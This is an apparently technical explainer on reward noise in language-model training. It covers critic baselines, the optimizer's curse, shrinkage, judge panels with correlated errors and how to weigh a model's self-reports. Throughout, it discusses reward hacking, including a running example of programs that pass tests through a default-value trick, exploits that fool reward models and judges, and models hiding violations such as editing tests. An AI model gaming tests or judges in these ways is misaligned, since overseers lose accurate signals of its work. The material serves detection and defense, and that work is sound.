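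EVPO (explained variance policy optimization) estimates the critic's explained variance for each batch. It uses the critic as the baseline when the estimate is positive and the batch average otherwise. In theory, the variance of the advantages is then no greater than it would be with the better of the two baselines. But the proof assumes the exact explained variance is known, while EVPO estimates it from a limited number of outputs.

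Pan and colleagues first confirmed that a bad critic harms training. When they trained a model with PPO on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, explained variance stayed low for about 150 steps. During that time, updates were large and erratic, and the success rate was poor. Using the batch average for the first 50 steps, or training the critic alone for 200 steps beforehand, made learning faster and steadier. They also added noise to the predictions of a well-trained critic for FrozenLake, a game about crossing slippery ice. Performance fell as the noise grew, and collapsed at the highest level.

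They then compared EVPO with two methods that use a critic (PPO and a variant, StarPO-S) and two that don't (GRPO and DAPO). WebShop is a simulated online shop in which the model must buy a specified product. The maths runs used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and the other runs used a 3-billion-parameter one.

| Method | Sokoban | FrozenLake | WebShop | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.9% | 13.3% | 2.5% | 33.2% |
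| PPO | 31.4% | 61.1% | 25.2% | 37.3% |
| StarPO-S | 45.5% | 35.9% | 17.8% | 37.1% |
| GRPO | 15.6% | 23.4% | 14.3% | 37.9% |
| DAPO | 16.2% | 20.7% | 12.7% | 38.5% |
| EVPO | 60.4% | 68.4% | 30.3% | 41.6% |

Critics helped most in the multi-turn tasks, and EVPO came first in all four tasks. On three tasks, it relied on the batch average early and increasingly on the critic later. On FrozenLake, it began to move back to the average around step 80, when learning stalled. Switching at zero worked better than switching at −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 or 0.2. EVPO needs as much memory as PPO because it keeps training the critic even when it isn't using it. Pan and colleagues did not test EVPO with learned reward models.

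A better baseline doesn't correct a wrong reward. The critic learns to predict the verifier's verdicts, including the mistaken ones, and a baseline changes how much the updates vary but not their average direction. Training therefore still reinforces a program that passes using the default-value trick.

### Filtering returns and probability ratios

Two other methods apply a Kalman filter to different quantities. *K-Score* (Xia and Li, 2025) filters the average return, where a return is the total reward from a given point on, and uses the result in place of a running mean and standard deviation. With PPO, this cut the training needed to balance a simulated pole from 306 episodes to 77, and to land a simulated spacecraft from 991 to 750. However, the method divides by the uncertainty about the average, which is usually much smaller than the spread of the returns. This makes the advantages larger,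 so some of the speed-up may come from bigger steps. Xia and Li also had to choose the noise settings, Q and R, by hand, and the results varied erratically with them. With R at 1, the pole task took 69 episodes with Q at 0.01, 170 at 0.1 and 98 at 1.

*Online Causal Kalman Filtering for Stable and Effective Policy Optimization* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) smooths probability ratios rather than rewards. When the training software makes several updates from one batch of outputs, it weights each token (a word or part of one) by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and these ratios can jump from one token to the next. The filter smooths the logarithm of the ratio, using only the current and earlier tokens. With this method, Qwen3-4B averaged 37.9% accuracy on the 2024 AIME maths competition, compared with 27.3% for GRPO and 32.7% for GSPO, which uses one ratio for the whole output.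 The best setting smoothed very heavily, with Q at a millionth of the noise variance, which implies a long-run gain of about 0.001. A setting that followed the ratios more closely did worse.

### Why the best score is usually too high

Suppose a policy writes 16 equally good answers, and a judge scores each with unbiased noise. Hu and Tang (2026) note in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that the top score will on average be 1.77 standard deviations of that noise too high. The highest score is probably highest because noise happened to raise it. If the answers all deserve 6 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the top score averages 6.9.

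Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). It arises whenever someone chooses the option with the highest estimated value. For equally good options, the average excess is 0.85 standard deviations with three options, 1.03 with four and about 2 with 30. As the number of options N grows, the excess approaches the square root of 2 ln N, according to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026). That formula is too high for small numbers, giving 2.35 for 16 options, which is more than the average excess for 30. The excess is smaller when the options really differ, because the option chosen is then often the best one. In Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, the excess for three options falls from 0.85 to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.21 when they are two apart.

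Choosing the top score may still be the right decision, but *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, explains that it is a mistake to take the winner's score as an estimate of its value. This matters when a developer reports the score, compares it with a threshold or uses it to decide whether a change was worthwhile. For example, each figure in the table of EVPO results is the highest success rate that a method reached during training, measured repeatedly on the same 32 test cases. All of the figures are therefore probably too high, and the three-point lead in maths is less certain than the larger leads.

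Hu and Tang measured the effect in loops in which a Qwen model rewrites its own instructions. In each round, the model proposes four new versions, and the software keeps the best one if it beats the current version on a small set of test items. They also scored the results on 600 items that the loop never used. With 16 items for selection, the final score on those items was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on the unused items. With 256, it was 1 to 5 points above. Most proposals after the first round made the model worse. This increases the overstatement, because the loop accepts a harmful change only when noise raises its measured score enough to beat the current version. A change that lowers performance by one standard deviation of the noise still has a 16% chance of looking like an improvement, and when it does, its measured effect is on average 1.53 standard deviations too high.

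### Shrinking scores towards the mean

The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is to combine each score with what one would have expected beforehand. This is the Kalman update again, with the average output as the old estimate. If true quality varies between outputs with variance S around a mean μ, and the scores have noise variance R, then

$$\text{estimated quality} = \mu + \frac{S}{S+R}\,(\text{score} - \mu)$$

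The fraction is the shrinkage factor. When signal and noise variance are equal, it is one half, so an output that scores 4 points above average is probably only 2 points better than average. If there are 16 outputs and both standard deviations are 1, the scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, and the highest is on average 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50 above the mean. Shrinkage halves this to 1.25, which is the top-scoring output's average true advantage. If all the outputs are equally good, S is zero and the formula puts every output at the mean.

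Shrinkage doesn't change the ranking when every score is equally noisy, but it can when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose the mean is 6 and S is 1. An output that scores 9 with a noise variance of 4 has an estimated quality of 6.6, while one that scores 8 with a noise variance of 1 has an estimated quality of 7.0, so the output with the lower score is the better choice.

Commenters on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a forum post about the remedy, object that the source of the prior expectation is unclear. In AI training, it can come from the other outputs. Scoring the same outputs twice gives an estimate of R, and subtracting R from the variance of the scores gives S. Hu and Tang used a similar method on rewritten instructions. With 16 test items, the winners' measured advantage over the other candidates was on average 5.0 points too high before shrinkage and within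 0.6 points of the true value afterwards.

Better estimates did not improve the loops, however. Over whole runs, none of the acceptance rules that Hu and Tang tested, including one based on shrinkage, beat keeping the top scorer. This may be because the loops reuse the same items. The current instructions keep a score inflated by luck, and a new version has to beat it, which already makes the loop less likely to accept changes. A simpler way to report progress is to score the first and the current instructions on 64 unused items. This removes the average bias, although a single estimate is still off by about 6 points.

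The same formula can improve a baseline. If a prompt has four outputs and a true pass rate of 30%, the variance of the outputs' average score is 0.3 × 0.7 / 4, or about 0.05. If the variance of true pass rates across prompts is also about 0.05, the best estimate of this prompt's pass rate is halfway between its outputs' average and the average over all prompts. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) proposes shrinkage baselines for training with verifiable rewards.

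Shrinkage protects little against an exploit. A program that uses the default-value trick passes the tests every time, so running them twice shows no noise, and the estimated shrinkage factor is close to 1. Averaging repeated scores before choosing has the same weakness, and so does using a panel's average score to choose when the judges share an error.

If the noise in reward scores differs between good and bad outputs, picking the highest-scoring output can give worse results as the number of candidates grows. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) studies best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and a reward model picks one. Suppose scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for right answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for wrong ones. If one right answer is compared with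 one wrong answer, the right one scores higher 67% of the time. But a wrong answer is about 200 times as likely as a right one to score above 5 (0.6% against 0.003%), so in a large enough sample the highest-scoring answer is almost certainly wrong. The paper derives a warning sign for this problem that can be calculated from the scores alone, but it works best when the reward model separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well.

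### Clipping and squashing extreme scores

Clipping replaces any score outside a chosen range with the nearest limit. If five answers score 5, 6, 6, 7 and 40, and the developer clips at 10, the 40 becomes 10. PPO and GRPO also clip, but they limit the change in an output's probability.

| Score | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO advantage | −0.57 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.43 | +2.00 |
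| After clipping at 10 | −1.05 | −0.47 | −0.47 | +0.12 | +1.86 |

GRPO's division by the standard deviation already limits the outlier's advantage, so clipping hardly lowers it. Clipping mainly helps by making the other four answers easier to tell apart. If the 40 comes from an exploit, that answer still gets the largest reward.

Squashing passes scores through a curve that flattens at both ends, such as the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Raising a score from 0 to 2 then adds 0.38 to the reward, while raising it from 4 to 10 adds only 0.02. Squashing keeps the scores in the same order, but the policy gains little from pushing a high score higher.

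Both methods throw away information, which is a problem if extreme values are real. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the example of a stock-trading agent. Much of its true reward comes from rare, very large gains and losses, so clipping its rewards would leave it no reason to treat a ruinous loss as worse than a moderate one. Both methods also fail to stop a trick that makes wrong programs pass, because a pass/fail reward can't exceed 1.

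### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

A KL penalty might seem to make clipping unnecessary, because it charges the policy for moving towards rare outputs with extreme scores. Kwa and colleagues prove that this protection can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential:

$$e^{tx} \, \Pr(\text{error} > x) \to \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

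They write the score as true utility plus error. If the scores under the reference model are heavy-tailed, then no matter how high the target score or how small the KL limit, some policy exceeds the target and stays within the limit. If utility is also light-tailed, the extreme scores come from errors, and such a policy can have hardly more true utility than the reference model.

The proof uses a policy that almost always behaves like the reference model but occasionally writes an output with an enormous score.

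| | Heavy tail: chance of a score above x is 1/x³ | Light tail: chance is e^(−x) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in average score in either case below | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| KL if scores above 100 make up 1% of outputs | 0.082 | 0.94 |
| KL if scores above 10,000 make up 0.01% of outputs | 0.0017 | 1.00 |

With the heavy tail, the same gain requires less and less KL as the outputs become rarer and more extreme, while with the light tail the KL needed stays close to 1.

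The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the divergence are more likely to grow together under an ordinary KL penalty, in which case true utility may grow too. They are more worried about training that holds KL at a fixed value, because making a rare exploit more extreme then raises the score without increasing KL.

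These results about heavy tails and KL hold whether or not the error is independent of utility. The reassuring result does assume independence. If error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true utility without limit. Kwa and colleagues also study keeping only outputs that score above a threshold, again assuming independence. As the threshold rises, the average utility of those outputs returns to its ordinary value if the errors are heavy-tailed, and grows without limit if they are light-tailed enough.

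Strict selection on scores can yield only average quality even when the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. In one example, quality follows a normal distribution, and only outputs of middling quality have noisy scores. Nearly all of the very highest scores then belong to middling outputs whose errors happened to be large and positive.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that the scores were mostly close to normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model scores too highly. Using the best one in 1% of outputs would raise the average score by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13. Yet other researchers have found that optimising against reward models eventually lowers true quality, which light-tailed, independent errors would not cause. Kwa and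 colleagues think the errors probably depend on quality, because a policy trained to get high scores also learns features that make its answers worse.

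## Combining several judges or reward models

Running the same judge repeatedly does not remove a bias such as favouring long essays. A different judge may not share that bias, so developers often average the scores of several judges or reward models, or let them vote. The benefit depends on how often they make the same mistakes.

### Counting effective votes

Suppose k judges score an output, and each judge's error has variance σ². If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of their sum is kσ² for the individual errors, plus ρσ² for each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs. Averaging divides the sum by k, and so divides its variance by k²:

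$$\text{Var(average error)} = \frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2}{k^2} = \sigma^2 \, \frac{1 + (k-1)\rho}{k}$$

The average of n independent judges has an error variance of σ²/n. A panel's effective votes are the value of n that gives the same variance:

$$\text{effective votes} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Nine judges with an average error correlation of 0.391 are therefore worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones.

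| Judges | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.391 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.14 | 1.68 | 1.36 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.46 | 2.18 | 1.55 |
| 21 | 21 | 4.20 | 2.38 | 1.62 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 5.00 | 2.56 | 1.67 |

Extra judges soon stop helping because only the unshared part of their errors averages out. The limit is 1/ρ, however large the panel.

The formula needs the correlation between the judges' errors, which is lower than the correlation between their scores if the judges are reasonably accurate. Two perfect judges, for example, would have a score correlation of 1 but make no errors. *RoPoLL* (2026) puts score correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 among 13 judges into the formula's limit, so its result of 1.4 to 2.0 effective votes is probably too low.

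### Nine judges, about two votes

The figure of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine language models from seven model families on 1,000 items from each of four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the models judge whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they choose which of two hypotheses better explains some events, and in RewardBench, they choose the better of two answers. Each item in the first three datasets came with labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct.

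| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel's majority vote | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The last column simulates judges that make the same kinds of mistakes as the real ones, equally often, but vote independently. On MNLI, the real panel scored 22 points below this prediction, and questions that were hard for every judge explained only about 7% of the gap. All nine judges agreed on 319 items but were right on only 90.9% of them, whereas nine independent judges would almost never be unanimously wrong.

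Using models from different companies hardly reduced the correlation between judges' errors. It averaged about 0.44 for judges from the same family and 0.39 for judges from different families. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Changing the prompt's wording or the order of the labels made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.456. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge made the panel more accurate.

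These tasks are narrow, and the judges date from 2024 and 2025. Kohli also took a third of the items from those people disagreed on most, where the "correct" label may be only slightly more popular than another. Of the 51 MNLI items that every judge got wrong, 36 were in that third. The best judge's score is slightly too high because Kohli used the same items to pick that judge and to score it, but its lead of 6.5 points on SNLI is too large to be luck.

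Newer judges make fewer errors but appear to share more of them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared several panels on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench 2.

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy of a judge | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
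| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| All of the above | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The largest panel had the most effective votes, but the three newest judges were more accurate. Effective votes measure how independent the judges' errors are, not how many errors they make. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the newest judges were individually right only 71% of the time, and the mixed panel was more accurate than the three combined (71.3% against 68.0%).

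A panel can also beat all its members even when their errors are highly correlated. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used seven models, each with three prompts, to check product descriptions in four languages. The 21 judges had an error correlation of 0.36, which made them equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, yet their majority vote was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge. The comparison favours the panel, because 89% of the reference labels were accepted without human review after the panel agreed with them. But an expert who audited 400 of these labels overturned only 3%. Three models with one prompt each were more accurate than one model with three prompts (91.8% against 89.9%), so adding a model helps more than adding a prompt.

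Treating every vote as separate evidence makes comparisons between systems look too certain. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs of answers from one category and tested whether the judges preferred the better answers. In 28% of the draws, the preference was statistically significant when each vote counted separately but not when each pair counted once. The safe procedure is to combine the votes on each item, then use the number of items as the sample size.

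### Weighting judges by their errors

If the judges' errors are independent, the most precise average weights each judge in inverse proportion to its error variance, as in the Kalman filter. For example, if judge A's errors have variance 1 and judge B's have variance 4, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the average's error variance is 0.8.

With correlated errors, the best weights also depend on the covariances. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the errors and **1** is a column of ones, then

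$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1} \mathbf{1}$$

If the errors of A and B have a correlation of 0.5, the weights become 1 for A and 0 for B. A plain average of the two has a variance of 1.75, which is higher than A's alone, so averaging a panel can give a less accurate score than using its best member. With a higher correlation, B's weight is negative, because subtracting some of B's score cancels part of the error it shares with A.

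These weights assume unbiased scores and a known covariance matrix, and estimating that matrix requires trusted labels. Small errors in the matrix can change the weights a lot. When Kohli used the correlations between judges to set the weights, accuracy rose from 92.7% to 94.1% on RewardBench but fell from 88.7% to 86.2% on AlphaNLI. Weighting each judge by its accuracy was more stable but added only 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing elsewhere.

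### Estimating accuracy without labels

Dawid–Skene estimation, which Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone. It first takes the majority vote on each item as the provisional answer and counts how often each judge disagrees with it. It then uses those error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

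Suppose judge A is right 90% of the time, B and C are right 60% of the time, and good and bad outputs are equally common. If A votes to pass an output and the others vote to fail it, the odds that the output is good are

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} = 4$$

The probability of a good output is therefore 80%, and A overrules the majority.

The method assumes that judges' errors are independent given the true answer, so it treats agreement as evidence of accuracy. In the example, B and C would agree on 52% of items if their errors were independent. If they instead share enough errors to agree on 76%, the method would estimate their accuracy at 86% and A's at 61%. It would then give the two weak judges more weight than the strong one, and more data would make these wrong estimates more precise without correcting them.

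In Kohli's tests, Dawid–Skene lowered accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7%. Its best result was on AlphaNLI, where it raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%. This closed about 11% of the gap between the actual accuracy and the accuracy expected if the judges voted independently, the most that any stable method achieved on any of the four datasets. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* applies a similar idea to pairwise comparisons, jointly estimating the judges' reliability and the quality of the models they compare.

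### Pessimistic rules

Training pushes a policy toward outputs that some judge overrates. Pessimistic rules therefore lower the combined score when the judges disagree, either by taking the minimum score or by subtracting a multiple of the scores' spread from their mean.

| Scores from three judges | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6 (an honest answer) | 6.0 | 6 | 6.0 |
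| 9, 8, 2 (an exploit that fools two judges) | 6.3 | 2 | 3.2 |
| 9, 9, 9 (an exploit that fools all three) | 9.0 | 9 | 9.0 |

Both rules assume that at least one judge does not reward the exploit and that all the judges use the same scale. If the scales differ, the minimum mostly reflects the judge that generally gives the lowest scores.

For pass/fail verdicts, taking the minimum means that every verifier must accept an output. Two independent verifiers with the error rates of the running example (10% false positives and 20% false negatives) would accept only 1% of wrong programs but reject 36% of correct ones, so J would fall from 0.70 to 0.63. The minimum can still be worth using in training, where exploitable false positives do far more damage than random false negatives.

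Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested rules for combining reward models. They pretrained five copies of Google's T5 model that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same data. The resulting reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary answers. They disagreed much more about the outputs of a policy trained against one of them, especially if they came from different pretraining runs.

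The researchers then combined the scores of five reward models at a time to pick the best of several summaries. A larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than the original policy's output 85.3% of the time when a single reward model made the choice, 87.3% when five that shared their pretraining did, and 90% when five that were pretrained separately did. Combining reward models also reduced reward hacking in reinforcement learning. How the scores were combined mattered less than which models were used. Taking the mean usually gave the best or nearly the best results, and taking the minimum did somewhat worse overall.

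Some failures got past every reward model in the ensemble. Policies trained to be helpful wrote about half of their answers as lists, although only 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists. Summaries doubled in length, and policies trained for factual accuracy left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models all extrapolated in the same wrong direction once the policy's outputs no longer resembled the training data. The reward models then agree, so penalizing disagreement does not correct the error.

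### Errors that agreement hides

Afrin and Shihab show why disagreement is an unreliable warning. Suppose each judge's error is the sum of a part c that all the judges share and an independent part u of its own. If disagreement is the variance of the scores around the panel's mean, then

$$\text{Var(average error)} = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{k}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{k-1}{k}\,\text{Var}(u)$$

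Disagreement doesn't depend on c at all. Consider two panels of four judges whose individual errors have the same total variance.

| | Shared variance | Individual variance | Variance of the average error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Panel B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.925 | 0.075 |

Panel B disagrees a tenth as much as panel A, but its average error has almost four times the variance.

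Analyzing the scores alone cannot identify the error that judges share without further assumptions. Four judges might all give an essay 8 because it deserves 8, or because it deserves 6 and each added 2 points for its length.

A trusted label can distinguish these cases, but noise in the label looks like an error that all the judges share. If a human rater scores an answer one point too low, every judge appears to have scored it one point too high. Afrin and Shihab show that label noise with variance τ² adds τ² to every variance and covariance of the measured errors. Suppose nine judges have independent errors with variance 1, and τ² is 0.5. The measured correlation is then 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.33, so the panel seems to have 2.45 effective votes instead of nine.

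Wrong pass/fail labels also inflate the measured correlation between judges' errors, particularly when the judges are accurate. If judges err independently on 5% of items and 3% of the trusted labels are wrong, the measured error correlation is again 0.33. Wrong labels may therefore account for some of the correlation among the newest judges. Kohli used the original RewardBench because language models supplied some of the labels in RewardBench 2. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation among small open models, but those models were wrong so often that a few bad labels could make little difference.

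Two trusted labels solve the problem if their errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. The auditor measures one judge's errors against the first label and another's against the second, then takes the covariance:

$$\text{Cov}(\text{score}_i - \text{label}_1,\; \text{score}_j - \text{label}_2) = \text{Cov}(\text{error}_i,\; \text{error}_j)$$

The noise in the labels cancels because each label enters only one side. In simulations, this recovered the true variance of the average error almost exactly. Two language models are unlikely to meet the condition, so Afrin and Shihab suggest labels from different mechanisms, such as an exact check and a held-out judge. When they compared two held-out reward models from different families, the rank correlation of their scores was 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where at least one of the models was clearly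 a poor guide to quality.

### The cost of shared error when choosing the best output

Shared error matters most when a developer uses the panel to pick a winner, since the highest score tends to be too high even with unbiased judges. For the best of N outputs, Afrin and Shihab prove that

$$\text{average overstatement} \le b + \sqrt{2 v \ln N}$$

Here v is the variance of the panel's average error, and b is any offset that applies to every answer to the prompt. The errors must have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. The limits below are for 32 outputs, with b = 0 and an error variance of 1 for each judge.

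| Panel | v | Limit on average overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1 | 2.63 |
| Nine judges, correlation 0.391 | 0.46 | 1.78 |
| Unlimited judges, correlation 0.391 | 0.39 | 1.65 |
| Nine independent judges | 0.11 | 0.88 |

On average, the chosen output's true quality is below that of the best output by at most 2√(2v ln N). The offset b doesn't affect this limit because it can't change which output is chosen. These limits don't cover a policy that trains against the panel, since training changes the errors. They are also hard to establish on real data. Afrin and Shihab used 80 pairs of answers to try to certify a version of the limit for maths problems, and estimate that a useful result would have needed about 100,000 pairs.

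One test compared ways of combining five reward models, using 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems. Averaging the five models' scores led to a correct choice about 3 percentage points more often than using one model, and overstated the chosen answer's score less. Taking the minimum score, penalising spread between the scores and using covariance-based weights each came within a percentage point of the plain average, and no rule was clearly better. The test could not have detected a small difference between the rules, because the model writing the answers was right only 3% of the time.

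### Modelling the shared error

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to remove the judges' shared error without trusted labels by assuming that a few hidden factors drive the scores. One factor is quality, and the others are confounders such as length or style.

CARE starts from the inverse of the covariance matrix of the scores, which shows how each pair of judges is related once the other judges are accounted for. It splits this matrix into one part for direct links between particular judges and another for factors that affect many judges at once. CARE treats the strongest factor as quality and weights each judge by how closely it follows that factor. A second version, for pass/fail verdicts and preferences, uses patterns across three groups of judges.

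The tests used 11 to 20 small models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. CARE had the lowest error on all six datasets with numerical scores. Its largest reduction in error, 26.8%, was relative to a majority vote, which is a weak way to combine numbers. The reduction relative to a plain average on the same dataset was 9%. The better version of CARE was the most accurate method on five of the six datasets of pass/fail verdicts and preferences.

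| Dataset | Majority vote | Average | Dawid–Skene | CARE, first version | CARE, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 69.1% | 69.0% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| Better of two answers (PKU) | 70.1% | 72.6% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Preferred reply on Reddit (SHP) | 62.6% | 63.4% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Better of two summaries | 60.0% | 68.3% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

The wrong version can be worse than a plain average, and choosing the right one takes some labelled data. CARE also reduced the damage from answers that contained only a stock phrase. A majority of the judges accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer 67% of the time, and CARE reduced this to 0%, but it only reduced the false positive rate for "Solution" from 56% to 37%.

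These gains are compatible with Afrin and Shihab's impossibility result, because CARE adds the assumption that quality is the strongest factor the judges share. If the judges respond more strongly to length, CARE will treat length as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify the quality factor when this assumption is in doubt. It seems open to doubt in training, where a policy that has learned an exploit can make the exploit the main difference between its outputs. CARE did about as well as the plain mean in Afrin and Shihab's comparison, but with only five judges it had little structure to work with.

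Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set to choose the voting rule. When they did this with 100 labelled examples for each of eight factuality datasets, plain majority voting performed best on all eight.

### Choosing signals that fail differently

A different kind of signal can help a panel more than another judge does. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven language models decide whether each of 3,241 programs was correct. Replacing one vote with the result of running a fifth of the available tests raised the panel's accuracy from 82.4% to 85.6%. One vote can change the outcome only when the panel splits four to three, so the whole gain came from the 16% of programs with that split. In one case, four judges rejected a correct formula, one of them after deriving a wrong formula of its own, and the test result reversed the decision.

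The panel's effective votes did not measurably change, so that number would have been a poor guide to whether the tests were worth adding. The tests alone were right 87.6% of the time, so combining them with the panel's other votes lowered accuracy. The tests had an advantage, because they were a subset of those that defined a correct program and could never reject one. *JuryProbe* (2026) takes a similar approach to factual claims. Judges without a reference often miss the same false statements, so it checks the riskiest acceptances against evidence.

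A developer can compare possible additions by running each one on the same known-bad outputs and counting how many get past both it and the existing signals. In the running example, the tests accept 70 wrong programs, all of which use the default-value trick. A second test suite with a false positive rate of 10% would accept only seven of them if its errors were independent of the first suite's, but it would accept all 70 if it also accepted default values.

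Suppose the developer adds a judge that reads the code, recognises the trick four times out of five and wrongly rejects a tenth of the correct programs. If a program must satisfy both the tests and the judge, 14 wrong programs and 216 correct ones pass. The share of passing programs that are wrong falls from 23% to 6%. J is still 0.7, because the rise in false negatives cancels the fall in false positives, but the trick now works a fifth of the time instead of always.

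Reviewers can then check a random sample of the outputs that both signals accept. A sample of 50 from these 230 programs has about a 97% chance of including at least one of the 14 wrong ones. Reviewers should run each program on new inputs before seeing the judge's explanation, since a persuasive explanation could lead them to repeat the judge's mistake. They also need fresh samples as training continues, because training now rewards the policy for programs that satisfy both the tests and the judge.

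## Weighing what a model says about itself

A judge may not recognise the default-value trick in a program, but the model that wrote the program may be able to report it. Self-reports can therefore catch errors that tests and panels of outside judges miss. But the value of a report depends on how often similar reports have turned out to be true.

### Four kinds of self-report

| Kind | Example from a coding model | How to check it |
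|---|---|---|
| Confidence | "There is an 80% chance that this program is correct." | Compare many such statements with trusted test results |
| Past conduct | "I returned a default value because I couldn't fix the bug." | Read the code and the log of commands |
| Future conduct | "I would not edit the tests to make them pass." | Put the model in that situation many times and count |
| Traits and aims | "I am cautious and have no hidden goals." | Turn the claim into predictions, or give the model a known aim and see whether it reports it |

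A model's statements about its confidence or past conduct can be checked against an output that already exists. Checking its predictions about its own behaviour takes repeated trials, and the model may behave differently if it recognises a trial as a test. Claims about its traits and aims are the hardest to check, because a word like "cautious" doesn't specify what the model should do in any particular case.

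### Scoring rules that reward honest confidence

A developer who wants honest confidence has to choose the reward for it carefully. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the squared difference between the stated probability q and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model's real chance of being correct is p, its average penalty is

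$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The model can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when q equals p. The model therefore gets the lowest penalty by stating its real chance of being correct. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. Absolute error lacks this property, as shown by the penalties for an answer with a 70% chance of being correct.

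| Stated confidence | Average squared error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under absolute error, the model does best by claiming certainty.

The Brier score also rewards telling good outputs from bad ones. In the running example, a model that states 30% for all 1,000 programs is accurate on average and has a penalty of 0.21. Suppose it instead states 80% for 300 programs, of which 240 are correct, and 9% for the other 700, of which 60 are correct. It is still accurate on average, but its penalty falls to 0.10.

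The outcome must come from a trusted check. If it comes from the test suite, the model learns to predict whether a program will pass the tests, and the best confidence it can state for a program that uses the default-value trick is 100%.

### Treating a report as evidence

By Bayes' rule, a report changes the odds of a violation by the ratio of two probabilities:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{violation})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{no violation})}$$

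Suppose a model breaks a rule in 50 of 1,000 cases, admits to 80% of these violations, and falsely reports a violation in 2% of the other cases. It makes 40 true admissions and 19 false ones, so an admission raises the probability of a violation from 5% to 68%. It reports no violation in the remaining 941 cases, ten of which are violations, so the lack of an admission lowers the probability to 1.1%.

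| Disclosure rate | Probability after an admission | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 34% | 4.1% |

At a 20% disclosure rate, an admission is still a good reason to investigate, but the overseer learns almost nothing from silence. If the model also falsely confessed in 10% of clean cases, an admission at the 80% disclosure rate would raise the probability of misbehavior to only 30%.

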